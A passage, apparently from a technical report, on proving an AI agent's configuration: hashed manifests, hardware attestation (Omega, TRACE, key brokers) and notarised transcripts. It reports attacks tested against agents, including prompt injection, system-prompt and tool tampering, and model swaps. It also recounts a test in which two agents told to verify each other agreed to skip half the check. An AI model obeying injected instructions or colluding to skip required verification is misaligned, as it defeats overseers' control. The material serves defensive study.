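> ID = H(serialise(AID))

In each pair, the left entry describes the component. The right entry, V, contains what a verifier needs to check that an output came from that component, such as a public key. Serialising the document turns it into a string of bytes, and everyone who computes the ID must serialise it the same way.

The sample document belongs to a trading agent called VeriTradeBot. The core entry lists the dated OpenAI model gpt-4o-2024-05-13, the web address of the service, and the digests of two pieces of code, one that turns the agent's text into a request and one that extracts the answer from the response. The V entry lists a protocol and the public key of a notary, an outside party that vouches for the exchange with OpenAI's server. The agent's only tool, a price feed, has similar entries, except that a seven-member committee vouches for the prices. The last field is the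 agent's own digest, which a program has to leave out when it computes that digest.

Because the AID is derived from the configuration, the shop could not replace its model, a tool or the listed code and keep the same AID. Nguyen and Husain's system instead identifies an agent by the hash of its public key, which stays the same whatever software uses the key. The drawback of the AID is that partners have to learn a new one after every harmless edit, and even after a notary changes its key.

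The sample is not a complete declaration because it has no field for a system prompt, a guardrail or sampling settings. If the request-building code contains the prompt, that code's digest covers it, but a prompt in a separate file could change without affecting the ID. The ID is also a single hash of the whole document, so a partner needs to see every entry to check it. Grigor and colleagues were addressing a different problem, in which the company hosting the agent may cheat and the outside services are honest, so their V entries point to proofs that don't depend on the host. A platform that checks agents on its own machines needs the descriptive entries more than the V entries, and would have to add the missing fields.

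### Checks at registration, at deployment and at each request

At registration, the shop files its manifest. The platform can check that all eight components are present, that the model has a dated name and that every listed sub-agent has a digest. It then stores the leaves and salts, and signs a statement that the shop declared root d at a certain time. Others can also sign. In *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol for agents of different organisations, the supplier of a tool issues a signed credential that names the agent allowed to use it. The agent keeps these credentials in its registration record, where anyone can verify them. A dishonest agent gains nothing by copying them because they name a different agent. These steps happen before the refund agent runs, so the platform's statement still records only what the shop declared and when.

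At deployment, the platform hashes the packaged program, prompt, guardrail, settings and tool list, and compares each digest with the declared one. It can read these directly because it needs them to start the agent. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, suggest that agents whose tools are fixed at the start are especially suitable for this, because the measurement can cover every tool available in the session. They present the idea as speculative, and it doesn't help with agents that pick up new tools as they work.

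An agent's configuration can change after the agent starts. An operator may override the prompt for a single session, or a tool's supplier may alter the tool after the shop has approved it, an attack that Gertler and colleagues call a "rug-pull". If the agent's calls to the model pass through the platform, the platform can compare the model name, prompt, tool list and sampling settings in each call with the manifest. Hashing the whole program again for every request would be slow, so a platform would more likely rely on the digest from the start and prevent changes to the program's files while the agent is running.

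The comparison has to run in ordinary code, outside the language model, because a model can treat a rule as negotiable. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe a test by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues in which two agents were told to verify each other's identity. In one run, the agents agreed that only one of them would verify the other.

When a digest doesn't match, the platform can refuse to run the agent, or run it and report the difference. If a thief has raised the refund limit, refusing stops the agent before any money leaves, but correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt would also stop all refunds. Su and colleagues would treat a mismatch as a change for a person to review, which suits an evaluator better than a payment system. The refund shop could avoid most false alarms by filing a new manifest before each update, and the platform could then refuse to run the agent after any other mismatch.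 The marketplace would still have to compare each new root with the one it had approved.

A useful statement would tell the marketplace what the platform looked at and when:

> Platform P checked agent A at time t, in reply to nonce n. The declared root and the running root were both d. P compared the model name, prompt, tools and sampling settings at this request. It compared the guardrail, joining code, starting notes and sub-agents at the last start.

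Su and colleagues similarly ask that evaluation reports list the hashed components and state whether the operator declared each digest, a build system recorded it or an attestation supports it. Without such a list, a match on three components looks the same as a match on eight. Standard formats don't yet support such a list. IETF's *EAT-AI-Agents* (2026), a draft from February, describes a signed token in which an agent's platform can report the hash of its model. It mentions prompts and tools only as possible future additions to the token.

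### The ATI experiment

Nguyen and Husain measured what a check of this kind adds to other defences. Their system, Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI), is a checkpoint of ordinary code that requests to an agent must pass. They tested it on eight simulated organisations that resemble universities. Each runs five agents, for admissions, financial aid, the registrar, student advising and outside contact. The organisations use six different frameworks, which are toolkits for building agents. The attacks involved two of the organisations.

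ATI has four layers that can block a request, and Nguyen and Husain switched them on one after another. The identity layer requires every request to have a valid signature. The trust layer checks the sender's certificate. The attestation layer checks the configuration of the agent about to answer, and the policy layer restricts what an agent can read from and write to the databases. Another layer keeps a log but doesn't block requests.

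Just before the agent's model runs, the attestation layer compares the model, the code of a web search tool, and the SHA-256 digest of the system prompt with the approved values recorded when the agent was set up. If any of the three differs, ATI refuses the request before it reaches the model.

Four of the fourteen attacks are relevant to this layer. In model replacement, the registrar's agent ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo, an old OpenAI model, instead of the approved model. In tool tampering, the web search returned false content and an instruction to leak data. In prompt tampering, an attacker added a hidden instruction to the agent's system prompt. In prompt injection, an attacker hid an instruction in the advising notes the agent reads for its work, without changing the configuration.

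Nguyen and Husain wrote each attack in five wordings and ran each wording three times on five agent models, for 75 trials per attack. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Five judge models read each trial and decided by majority vote whether the attack had failed. The table gives the share of trials in which the attack failed.

| Attack | No defence | Identity and trust layers | Attestation layer added |
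|---|---|---|---|
| Model replacement | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Tool tampering | 79% | 81% | 100% |
| System prompt tampering | 27% | 27% (inferred) | 100% |
| Prompt injection | 51% | 52% | 52% |

The 100% figures are less impressive than they look, because a program that compares two model names will always notice a difference, whatever the wording or agent model. The left column is more informative, because it shows how often an attack fails when nobody checks the configuration. The replacement model did the registrar's work, so nothing in its answers revealed the swap. An altered prompt succeeded against the agents in almost three quarters of the trials. Tampering with the search tool usually failed, because most models refused the harmful instruction. The five agent models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and current ones might refuse more or less often, which would change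 the left column but not the configuration comparisons.

Prompt injection still succeeded about half the time on average because it doesn't change anything the attestation layer checks. The agent has the declared model, tools and prompt, and the harmful text arrives as data. Results varied widely between models, with the attack always succeeding against two and failing 93% of the time against another.

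With all the layers on, ATI stopped 84% of attacks overall, up from 43%, and the agents completed 92% of ordinary tasks, compared with 91% without ATI. The checks took about 174 microseconds for a request with one database call, and about 191 in a second run on the same laptop. Verifying signatures took nearly all of that time. The configuration check took 0.2 microseconds, not counting the time to hash the prompt. A laptop can hash a few pages of text in microseconds, so the total would still be tiny next to a model call that takes a second or more.

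Some of the numbers should be read with caution. Nguyen and Husain ran the prompt-tampering attack only with no defence and with the attestation layer, and inferred the other columns from how the layers work. They excluded trials that failed because of software errors, which reduced the runs with no defence from 75 to 67. Four of the five judges were also among the agent models, so some models graded their own transcripts. Results for attacks that no layer addresses still varied by 10 to 25 percentage points from one column to the next, as much as the gain for tool tampering. The tool-tampering gain is nevertheless believable because it has an obvious reason and the result reached 100%.

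The set-up had larger limits. All eight organisations ran in a single process on one computer, and the checkpoint ran in the same process as the agents it was checking. The attestation layer compared values in memory and signed nothing. It identified the search tool by its module and function names, so an edit inside the function might have gone unnoticed. It also checked only the first agent to receive a request, not the agents to which that agent passed the work.

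Nguyen and Husain have released a software package that comes closer to what the marketplace needs. The calling agent's organisation writes the approved model, tool list and prompt digest into the agent's identity token. Each request must carry a signed report of what the agent is running, and the receiving organisation compares the report with the token. The published results come from the simulation, not this package. The report comes from the machine that hosts the calling agent, so an attacker who controls that machine can send the approved values regardless of what the agent is running.

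### What the hosting services record today

The large hosting services already do much of the record-keeping that a check would need. Amazon's platform creates a new fixed version of an agent's harness at every update, and each version includes the model and the system prompt, according to AWS's *AgentCore harness versioning and endpoints*. For agents that operators package themselves, AWS says a version is a snapshot of the packaged program and its protocol and network settings. The snapshot would include a prompt stored inside the package but not one that the agent fetches from elsewhere.

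Anthropic's platform keeps the full history of an agent's versions and lets the operator list it. When the shop's agent refers to a sub-agent, the reference stays fixed to one version, even after somebody updates the sub-agent. If the shop asks the platform for its agent's definition, the response contains the model, prompt, tools, version number and dates, but no digest or signature.

Google keeps less of a record for the managed agents on its Gemini API. As of August 2026, it did not yet offer versions or rollback for them, and the next call after an edit used the new definition. A caller can replace a saved agent's prompt and tools for a single call, but not its model. Instructions can come from both the agent's definition and a file called AGENTS.md, so a declaration would have to cover both. An operator can also have the platform load files from an online code repository. Google's example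 gives the repository's address but no version, so an edit to the repository may change the agent without changing its definition.

These services also give agents identities, but identifying an agent is different from checking its configuration. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, distinguish the identity of a model, of a configured agent, of a running program, and of someone acting with another's permission. Cloud systems are best at identifying running programs, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that this authenticates the container and not its content. Many companies don't do even this. In a survey the paper cites, 45.6% of organisations ran their agents on shared access keys.

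On 15 October 2026, Nguyen and Husain reviewed the public code of several open-source tools for governing agents, including Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. Any check of an agent's model or tools stayed inside the organisation that ran the agent, and they found no way for another organisation to see or repeat it. They also found that none of the popular frameworks they examined, including OpenAI's Agents SDK, Google's ADK and Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, gives an agent an identity that another organisation can verify.

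As far as this documentation shows, an outsider can't get a signed statement of an agent's configuration from Amazon, Anthropic or Google. The shop can look up its own agent's version and forward the platform's response to the marketplace, but the marketplace then receives an unsigned text file that the shop could have edited.

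## How hardware-backed attestation covers a hosted agent

Even if a hosting service signed statements about its customers' agents, the marketplace would still have to trust every employee who could alter the checking program or use the signing key. Security engineers use the term "trusted computing base" for everything, including people, that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. When the check runs in ordinary software, that base also includes the hypervisor, which divides a physical machine into virtual ones and can normally read and change the memory of each.

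A TEE removes most of this from the trusted computing base. In a confidential virtual machine, which runs inside a TEE, the processor itself encrypts the memory and signs the report. Bodea and colleagues designed Omega to withstand an attacker who controls the hypervisor, the host's operating system, the network and the storage. The marketplace would still have to trust the chip maker and the software inside the virtual machine, but an administrator at the platform could no longer edit the refund agent's prompt in memory.

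### The protocol in symbols

Suppose the refund agent runs in a confidential virtual machine alongside a small program, the checker. The checker builds the hash tree over the running configuration and computes its root, d. Assume for now that the checker is in the machine's memory from the start.

1. When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the initial contents of its memory. The result is the launch measurement, m.
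2. The marketplace sends a request with a nonce, n.
3. The agent produces an answer, y.
4. The checker computes the bound data, b, and passes it to the processor.
5. The processor signs m and b together with a key k that is tied to the chip.
6. The platform sends the marketplace the signed report R, the root d and the answer y.

In symbols:

> b = H(d ‖ n ‖ H(y))
>
> R = (m, b, Sign_k(m, b))

The checker sends a hash because the report has only a small field for custom data, 64 bytes on current AMD and Intel processors. Because the hash includes the answer y, the marketplace can connect that answer to the report.

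The verifier then makes three checks.

1. The signature is valid under the chip's key, and a chain of certificates leads from that key to AMD or Intel. The maker has not revoked any of them.
2. The launch measurement m equals the reference value for the platform's software.
3. The verifier computes H(d ‖ n ‖ H(y)) from the root it approved, the nonce it sent and the answer it received, and gets b.

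If somebody raises the refund limit, the checker gets a different root and the third check fails. It also fails if somebody resends last week's report or alters the answer on its way to the marketplace. An employee could replace the checker with a program that always reports the approved root, but this would change m.

The processor measures m itself but copies b without checking it. Any program in the virtual machine could supply the approved root while the agent used another prompt, so the third check is useless without the second. The marketplace can rely on b only if it knows that m belongs to software that computes the root correctly.

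If the platform publishes the source code, and everyone who builds it gets an identical program, the verifier can build the program and compute m. The verifier can also compute m from a published binary. If the platform keeps its checker secret, the marketplace has to take the reference value from the platform.

Imamura proposes a way around this that uses two more programs, both running in TEEs and both with public code. The builder builds a program from secret source code S and signs a report linking H(S) to the program's measurement. The auditor runs security tools on the same source and signs a report linking H(S) to their findings. A verifier checks that both reports contain the same H(S) and that the measurement in the builder's report equals the running machine's measurement m. The verifier then knows what the tools found in the code behind m without seeing that code.

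Imamura ran the auditor on Intel's SGX with Bandit, a tool that scans Python code for common security mistakes. The platform could still run many audits and show only the favorable ones, so Imamura advises relying parties to specify which audits they want. A clean Bandit scan would also be weak evidence that a checker is honest, because Bandit looks for careless code and a dishonest checker may be written carefully.

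### Measurements at launch and measurements later

The launch measurement covers only what is in memory when the virtual machine starts, often little more than the firmware that loads the operating system. The machine usually loads the refund agent's program and prompt from a disk some seconds later. The launch measurement is in the MEASUREMENT field of AMD's reports and the MRTD field of Intel's TDX reports. Neither value changes while the machine runs.

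For later events, a virtual machine can keep a log and protect it with a register that programs can extend but not overwrite. In Linux, a part of the operating system called the Integrity Measurement Architecture hashes files as programs open them, following a list of rules about which files to measure. It writes each file's path and hash fᵢ into the log and extends the register:

> rᵢ = H(rᵢ₋₁ ‖ fᵢ)

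An intruder could rewrite this log, much as the shop could rewrite and re-sign its hash-linked log, but could not set the register back to match. The verifier receives a signed copy of the register's value, recomputes the value from the log and rejects the log if the two differ.

Intel's TDX provides such registers in the processor. On AMD's SEV-SNP, they are provided by a virtual TPM, a software version of the TPM chip that runs in a protected part of the virtual machine. The verifier also has to trust that software, but the launch measurement can include it.

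Once the log has passed, the verifier goes through its entries. It could require one exact hash for the refund agent's prompt file, accept any of several recent versions of a software library, and reject the version with a known security hole. This is more flexible than checking a single digest for everything, but the log can miss things the agent uses. If the agent fetches its prompt from a database straight into memory, Linux never opens a prompt file, so it makes no entry. The log also doesn't record what a program did after it was loaded.

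### Three comparisons for a confidential container

Operators often package an agent as a container, a bundle of a program and the files it needs to run. *Confidential Containers*, an open-source project, runs containers inside confidential virtual machines and extends the measurements to the container's contents. A container policy lists the digests of the permitted container images. Before launch, the host hashes this policy and places the hash in a field of the hardware report. After launch, a policy engine inside the virtual machine hashes the policy it has received and starts a container only if this hash matches the field and the policy permits the image.

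Imamura describes three comparisons that the verifier makes.

| Comparison | What the verifier compares | What it establishes for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine | The launch measurement with its reference value | The expected policy engine is running |
| Container policy | The policy hash in the report with the hash of the approved policy | The engine is applying the approved policy |
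| Container image | The image digest in the policy with the approved image's digest | The agent's packaged program and files are the approved ones |

The host, which the verifier does not trust, supplies the policy hash. This is safe because the host cannot change the hash after launch, and the verifier can see which policy the host chose.

Suppose the prompt is a file in the image and a thief changes the limit from 100 to 1,000. The image's digest changes, so the policy engine won't start it. If the thief writes a new policy that permits the new image, the policy hash in the report no longer matches the approved one. If the thief replaces the policy engine with one that permits everything, the launch measurement changes.

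The joining code is normally in the image, and so is the list of tools if the shop packages it there. A guardrail in a separate container needs its own entry in the policy. None of the three comparisons covers a prompt that the agent downloads after it starts. The shop could move the prompt into the image, but then every edit would require a new image. Alternatively, it could include a checker that hashes the downloaded prompt and puts the root in b. The image contains only the descriptions and addresses of the two tools, and the payment company's software runs on other machines.

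To a customer, Amazon's Nitro Enclaves look similar. They are isolated areas that produce signed measurements, and researchers often use them to build attestation systems. But as Imamura points out, they rely on the hypervisor. Amazon supplies it, so Amazon remains in the trusted computing base. A Nitro Enclave can assure the marketplace that the shop's own staff have not tampered with the agent, but not that Amazon hasn't.

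### Omega

Starting a separate confidential virtual machine for every agent would be slow. Bodea and colleagues measured a start time of 18.12 seconds, against about 6.5 for an ordinary virtual machine. If the shop started a new refund agent for each customer, each customer would wait 18 seconds. AMD's design also limits a physical machine to about 500 confidential virtual machines. Omega, which Bodea and colleagues presented in December 2025, instead puts many agents into one confidential virtual machine that is already running.

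The agents may belong to competing companies, so Omega must keep them apart. AMD's processors can divide a confidential virtual machine into privilege levels, and software on one level cannot access the memory of a more privileged one. Level 0 contains a small monitor with a virtual TPM. Level 1 contains the platform software, which handles storage, the network and the graphics processor (GPU). It also contains an orchestrator that starts the agents. The agents run on level 2 in separate areas of memory. They have no direct access to the network or the disks, so their tool calls must go through level 1.

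A large language model usually runs on a GPU, whose memory a hypervisor can normally read. Omega uses an NVIDIA H100 in its confidential mode. The platform software first checks the GPU's signed report on its identity, firmware and mode. It then sets up an encrypted channel to the GPU, which rejects requests that arrive any other way.

Omega's attestation has two stages. In the first, which takes place on first contact, the user sends a nonce and Omega creates a key pair for the connection. The free field of the processor's report then covers the nonce, the hash of the GPU's report and the hash of the new public key. After checking all this, the user shares an encryption key with that instance of Omega and does not have to repeat this stage.

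For each request, Omega measures only what is new. It hashes the agent's code, the model and the agent's rules when they are first loaded, and stores the digests in protected memory. When the agent finishes a task, Omega hashes the user's input, the user's rules and the result. It combines the new digests with the stored ones and a fresh nonce in a report for the user. Bodea and colleagues call this differential attestation.

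Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent 1.6, while the input and output added about 0.2. Omega does not have to repeat the first three steps, which total 25.5 seconds, for every request, but the user then relies on stored digests. Bodea and colleagues assume that a component that passed the check keeps behaving as measured, and do not defend against an attacker who takes it over later. They also used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols mathematically, to prove that if the hardware's reports are sound, a valid report means the result came from a genuine instance of Omega.

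Omega can enforce rules on tool calls outside the language model. With the functions its rule language provides, the shop could permit one refund of up to 100 dollars per task:

```
allow_refund :- functionIs("refund")
                ∧ le(argVal("amount"), 100)
                ∧ le(numCalls("refund"), 1)
```

In tests with hidden malicious instructions, five types of attack succeeded in 90% to 100% of attempts without rules, and in none with them. Bodea and colleagues wrote a rule to fit each attack, and one of the five requires the user to approve a transfer, so blocking that attack depends on the user paying attention. The rules also only partly restored the agents' accuracy. One model made the correct tool call in 99% of ordinary tasks, in 71% when the hidden instructions were present, and in 81% when the rules were also active.

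An agent in Omega starts in about a tenth of a second, 181 times faster than in its own confidential virtual machine, and a group of agents needs about a tenth of the memory. Each step of a task took 5% to 20% less time than with separate confidential machines. Omega was 7% slower than unprotected virtual machines and 36% slower than unprotected containers. In a simulation of 10,000 agents on 64 machines, the slowest 1% of requests waited 38 seconds or more when each agent had its own confidential virtual machine. Omega cut that wait about twentyfold.

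However, the prototype did not yet have the privilege levels, so Bodea and colleagues measured its speed without them. They also left out the measured start-up. They timed a single switch between levels at about 0.01 milliseconds and estimated that the levels would lengthen a task by at most 0.03%. The estimate is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that the separation between agents works in the complete system. The time per step also excludes the time spent calculating measurements. Level 1 contains Linux and an orchestrator written in Python, both large pieces of software. A serious flaw in either could expose every agent in the machine, whereas giving each agent its own machine would confine the damage to one agent.

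### A TRACE record, field by field

Omega produces reports in its own format, which a partner's software would have to be adapted to read. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an attempt at a common format. The confidential computing company OPAQUE developed it with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and an Abu Dhabi research institute, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026). OPAQUE opened it in June 2026, and the Linux Foundation took over its governance on 25 August.

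AgenTrust's *TRACE* (2026), the description that accompanies the software, prints a sample record for an agent that processes payments. The record has twelve fields.

| Field | What the sample contains | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| `eat_profile` | The version of the format, 0.1 | Software inside the TEE |
| `iat` | The time of issue | Software inside the TEE, from whatever clock it reads |
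| `subject` | The agent's name | The organisation's identity system |
| `model` | Anthropic as provider, the model's name and version, and a digest of its weights | Operator or provider; software in the TEE can hash the weights only if it has them |
| `runtime` | AMD SEV-SNP, a measurement, and a web address at AMD | The processor takes the measurement; AMD runs the address |
| `policy` | A digest of the rules, their version, and the mode "enforce" | Software inside the TEE hashes the rules; the operator writes them and chooses the mode |
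| `data_class` | "Confidential" | The operator's own label |
| `tool_transcript` | A digest of the list of tool calls, and their number, 3 | Software inside the TEE |
| `build_provenance` | SLSA level 2, the builder, and a digest | The service that built the software |
| `appraisal` | "Affirming", and the verifier's address | An outside verifier |
| `transparency` | The address of an entry in a public log | The log |
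| `cnf` | A public key for checking the record's signature | Software inside the TEE |

AgenTrust describes every field as independently verifiable, but the fields need very different kinds of verification. The processor measures only the value in `runtime`. A partner can check the digest of the rules against an approved copy, if it trusts the software behind that measurement. It cannot confirm that "confidential" is the right label without seeing the data. The sample record also gives two different dates, 23 June 2025 in its `iat` field and 23 June 2026 in its log address. This is surely a slip in an example, but a valid signature would not have revealed it.

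The sample has no field for a system prompt, a list of available tools or sampling settings. The digest of tool calls covers only the tools that the agent used, so a third tool that it never called would not appear in the sample. The shop could still cover the missing items by packaging them in an image that the measurement includes.

A partner must also check which component was measured. AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* (2026) describes a gateway that runs in a TEE and produces TRACE records for tool calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Before it accepts any calls, the gateway hashes its own code, settings and rules, and on AMD and Intel machines it places the digest in the free field of the hardware report. It then allows, blocks or partly redacts each call and writes the decision to a hash-linked log. The agent runs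 outside the gateway's TEE, so the hardware measurement in these records identifies the gateway, not the agent.

For the refund shop, such a record could prove that a $100 limit applied to every refund request sent through the gateway, even after somebody changed the prompt to allow $1,000. It would not show the marketplace that the prompt had changed, and it would omit refunds the agent sent by another route. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) confirms that a record currently covers which tools the agent called, which rules were loaded and the result of applying the rules to each call. The project plans to cover the tool's own server later.

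Two settings can weaken the record further. In advisory mode, the gateway logs a call that breaks the rules but lets it through. In software mode, which developers can use to try the gateway on a laptop, the gateway signs records without any hardware report. The signature is valid in both cases, so the marketplace also has to check the mode and the platform.

### The digest of a closed model

The sample includes a digest of the model's weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The model is Claude, whose weights Anthropic does not publish, and an agent normally sends requests to it over the network. The software that writes the record therefore has no weights to hash and must copy a digest that someone else supplied.

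*Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), treats a model's digest as a claim that a named party attests. This is the right way to read the digest field in the record. If Anthropic signed the digest, the marketplace could hold the company to it and notice when the company declared a new one. If the shop filled it in, the digest would add nothing to the model's name. Either way, the hardware signature on the rest of the record would not make the digest more reliable, because the measured machine never held the weights. AgenTrust's description of TRACE includes the digest but doesn't explain who would compute it for a model that runs elsewhere.

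The field is more useful for an open-weight model, which anyone can download. If the shop ran one inside the TEE, software there could hash the file it loaded, as Omega does, and the marketplace could compare that hash with one from its own copy. Under the draft standard *AIR v1* (2026), the program that loads the model inside the TEE also signs a receipt after every request, with the model's identity and hashes of the input and output. A company with a closed model could issue such receipts from its own TEEs, which would let outsiders see when the weights changed, though not what the digest stood for.

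### Who gains from TRACE

TRACE's backers have a commercial interest in hardware evidence. OPAQUE sells confidential computing, AMD and Intel make the processors, and Microsoft rents out machines that contain them. The Abu Dhabi institute TII is to run a reference installation for government-controlled AI (TII, 2026). Siddique, whom Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation takes on TRACE* (2026) identifies as OPAQUE's chief platform officer, openly describes a business model in which anyone may produce records for free and companies would pay for an authority that vouches for them, much as websites have paid for certificates.

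Siddique concedes that a commercial authority would bring back some of the concentration that an open format is meant to avoid, and that a format tends to drift towards the needs of its largest user. Siddique also acknowledges that the evidence is reliable only if nobody has physical possession of the machine, since researchers have extracted signing keys from fully updated AMD and Intel systems. The governance is also unsettled. The August announcement named CoSAI as host of the technical work, but the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE later removed every mention of CoSAI from their statements, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

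The software had nearly 135,000 downloads in its first ten weeks, but automated systems often download such packages repeatedly, so the count is a poor measure of how many agents produce TRACE records. The project has checked its verifier against genuine reports from an AMD machine at Microsoft and an Intel machine at Google, which is better evidence of progress. As of July 2026, it had not done the same for TPMs.

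### Releasing keys only to an approved agent

A report helps only if somebody reads and acts on it. A busy marketplace might log a failed check and pay anyway. A stricter arrangement withholds something the agent needs until its attestation passes. For the refund agent, this could be the password for the payment company's service. Without it, an agent with the wrong configuration could still talk to customers but couldn't send them money.

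The party that holds the secret runs a key broker. The exchange uses the same report as before, with a public key in place of the answer.

1. The broker sends a fresh nonce n.
2. Software inside the TEE creates a key pair. The private key never leaves the TEE.
3. The software puts H(d ‖ n ‖ pk) into the free field, where pk is the public key, and the processor signs the report.
4. The broker checks the signature chain, the launch measurement m and the configuration root d.
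5. If all are correct, the broker encrypts the secret with pk and sends it. Only the TEE that made the key pair can decrypt it.

The public key is there to stop an impostor from forwarding an honest machine's report and collecting the secret. The root d is just as important, because if the broker checked only m and the agent downloaded its prompt after launch, the broker would give the payment password to an agent with any prompt.

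AI companies could use the same method to protect their models. Siddique describes a proposed format for this, the Weight Custody Manifest, in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. For example, a bank might want to run a confidential model on its own machines, while the model's maker wants only approved software to be able to open it. The maker delivers the weights encrypted. A manifest signed by the maker and the key's custodian lists the measurements of the approved software and the hardware evidence that the broker must require, including GPU evidence where the policy calls for it.

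In a demonstration, Siddique sent a broker two requests that differed only in the software measurement. The broker released the key for the approved measurement and refused the other request because its measurement was not on the list. Both attestation reports were synthetic, the key was a placeholder, and the test involved no model and no TEE. The test shows that the comparison works as written, but keeping the key inside real hardware and getting it back are harder.

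Once software has the key, it keeps it even if the configuration later changes. If the refund agent received the payment password on Monday and somebody overrode its prompt on Tuesday, it could keep making payments. The Weight Custody Manifest therefore requires the software to renew its permission at set intervals, and to stop work and erase the key if it fails to renew. The approved software has to carry out these steps itself, and Siddique warns that a program may mark a key as erased while a copy remains in memory. A simpler remedy for payments would be for the broker to issue passwords that expire after a few minutes, so that an altered agent would soon have to pass the check again.

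The arrangement fails if the wrong software is approved. Siddique notes that an approved program with a function that exports the weights still has that function after it passes attestation. The broker is another point of failure. DigiCert, a company that sells digital certificates, recommends the same kind of release for AI models in older medical devices, and says devices without a passing attestation should get no key. This is safer against tampering, but a broken broker or an outdated reference value would also stop devices that had nothing wrong with them.

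## Checking models and tools that run outside the platform

The hosting platform can't measure the payment company's refund tool, or the refund agent's model if that model runs on an AI company's servers. The platform has only the shop's code for sending requests to these companies and handling their replies.

When the requests pass through a gateway that can read them, the platform can still sign a narrower statement:

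> Platform P says that at time t, agent A sent request q to the server at address s and received response r.

The server proves its address with a certificate when the encrypted connection opens. The platform can check the contents of a request to the model against the manifest. A request to the payment company contains the order number and the amount. But the platform can't tell which model produced a response, whether the AI company added its own instructions, or whether the customer received the money.

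The marketplace also has to trust the platform's account of what was sent and received. A saved copy of the connection wouldn't prove that account, because TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, gives both ends the same secret keys. Whoever controls the agent's end could use them to forge a reply from the server.

### VET: one proof per component

Grigor and colleagues designed VET (Verifiable Execution Traces) for people who don't want to trust the host, meaning whoever controls the machine with the joining code. VET's Agent Identity Document states how to check each part of the agent.

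The agent's core, its language model, reads the transcript h of everything so far and returns a text y and a set of tool calls. A call names a tool t and an input x, and the tool's result r joins the transcript. Each component needs its own proof system, a way to produce and check evidence for one kind of step:

> Core: (y, calls) = Core(h)
>
> Tool t: r = toolₜ(x)

To check a refund instruction, the verifier checks the proof for every step, confirms that the steps fit together, and looks for the instruction among the agent's outputs and tool calls.

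Grigor and colleagues prove that this works if every component's proof system works, but only against a limited set of attackers. Let Adv(i) be the set of attackers that component i's proof system withstands. For the refund agent and its two tools:

> Adv(agent) = Adv(core) ∩ Adv(order lookup) ∩ Adv(refund tool)

If a false instruction passes and all the steps fit together, the attacker must have beaten at least one component's proof system and forged a proof. Suppose the shop uses a notary to prove its model calls and a TEE to prove its order lookups. Someone who extracts the TEE's signing key can forge proof of an order that never existed. The real model may then approve a refund for that order, and the proof of the model call would be genuine.

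### Notarised transcripts and TEE proxies

A notarised transcript, which Grigor and colleagues call a Web Proof, lets an outsider check what a server sent without any change to the server. It uses a notary, an independent party that takes part in the connection but can't read it.

1. The host opens a connection to the model provider together with the notary. Each has part of the secret keys, so neither can complete the connection alone.
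2. They jointly encrypt the request. To the provider it looks like any other request.
3. The provider replies, and only the host can read the reply.
4. The notary signs a commitment to the transcript, a short value that fixes the content without revealing it.
5. The host shows the marketplace the parts it wants to prove and keeps others hidden, such as the password for the provider's service.
6. The marketplace checks the notary's signature and the server's identity. It then checks that the declared code would have built this request and would extract this refund instruction from the reply.

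A TEE proxy is simpler. The host sends the request to a small program inside a TEE. The program opens the connection to the server, forwards the request, and signs the request and reply together. The marketplace checks the program's attestation and signature. Unlike a notary, the proxy handles the full text, including prompts and passwords, so a leak from the TEE would expose them.

Grigor and colleagues estimate how long each method takes compared with an ordinary call.

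| Method | Where it fits | What the verifier trusts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE proxy | Remote models and tools | The chip maker, the TEE and the remote server | About 1× |
| Notarised transcript | Remote models and tools | The notary and the remote server | 2–5× |
| TEE around the computation | Models and tools on the host's own machine | The chip maker and the TEE | 1–1.3× |
| Repeated execution by a committee | Small programs that always give the same result | An honest majority | One run per member |
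| Cryptographic proof of the computation | Very small local models and tools | The cryptography | 100–10,000× |

They also measured the two remote methods on short messages. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered in 1.80 seconds directly, 1.97 seconds through a TEE proxy and 2.46 seconds with a notary. By the 32nd message of a conversation, the notarised call took 6.61 seconds. Each request repeats the whole conversation, and the notary's work grows with the amount of text but not with the size of the model. Grigor and colleagues describe the overhead as typically below three times, but at the 32nd message four of the five models they tested exceeded that, and the fastest model's notarised call took almost eight times as long as its direct call. Summarising older messages would keep the requests shorter.

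Notary capacity is another constraint. The public notary they tried accepted 4 kilobytes of requests per session, which a long system prompt could fill by itself. Their own notary accepted 64 kilobytes.

One example is VeriTrade, an agent that trades cryptocurrency and attaches proofs to each decision. It gets prices and prediction-market data through a TEE proxy because this information is public. It uses notarised transcripts for its calls to Claude Haiku 4.5 because they contain a secret key and perhaps a private prompt. A decision took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 4.2 seconds when the model calls also went through the proxy. The extra delay hardly matters for occasional trades, and a customer waiting for a refund would probably accept it too.

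Even with valid proofs, a dishonest host could run VeriTrade several times and publish only the trade it preferred. Anyone who stole the notary's signing key could also forge transcripts. Several organisations could share the notary's role, or the notary could run in a TEE, which added about 12% to the time of a 32-message session.

VET also assumes that every outside service behaves as specified and does not collude with the host. A notarised transcript can therefore prove that Anthropic's server returned a reply to a request for Claude Haiku 4.5. It cannot prove that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the reply, because the provider itself reports which model it used.

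### Statistical tests for a substituted model

A provider can save money by serving a smaller model or a quantised one, with weights rounded to fewer bits. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) examined ways for a customer to detect this and for a provider to evade detection.

| Test | What the auditor does | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity questions | Asks the model who developed it | A system prompt that gives a false name |
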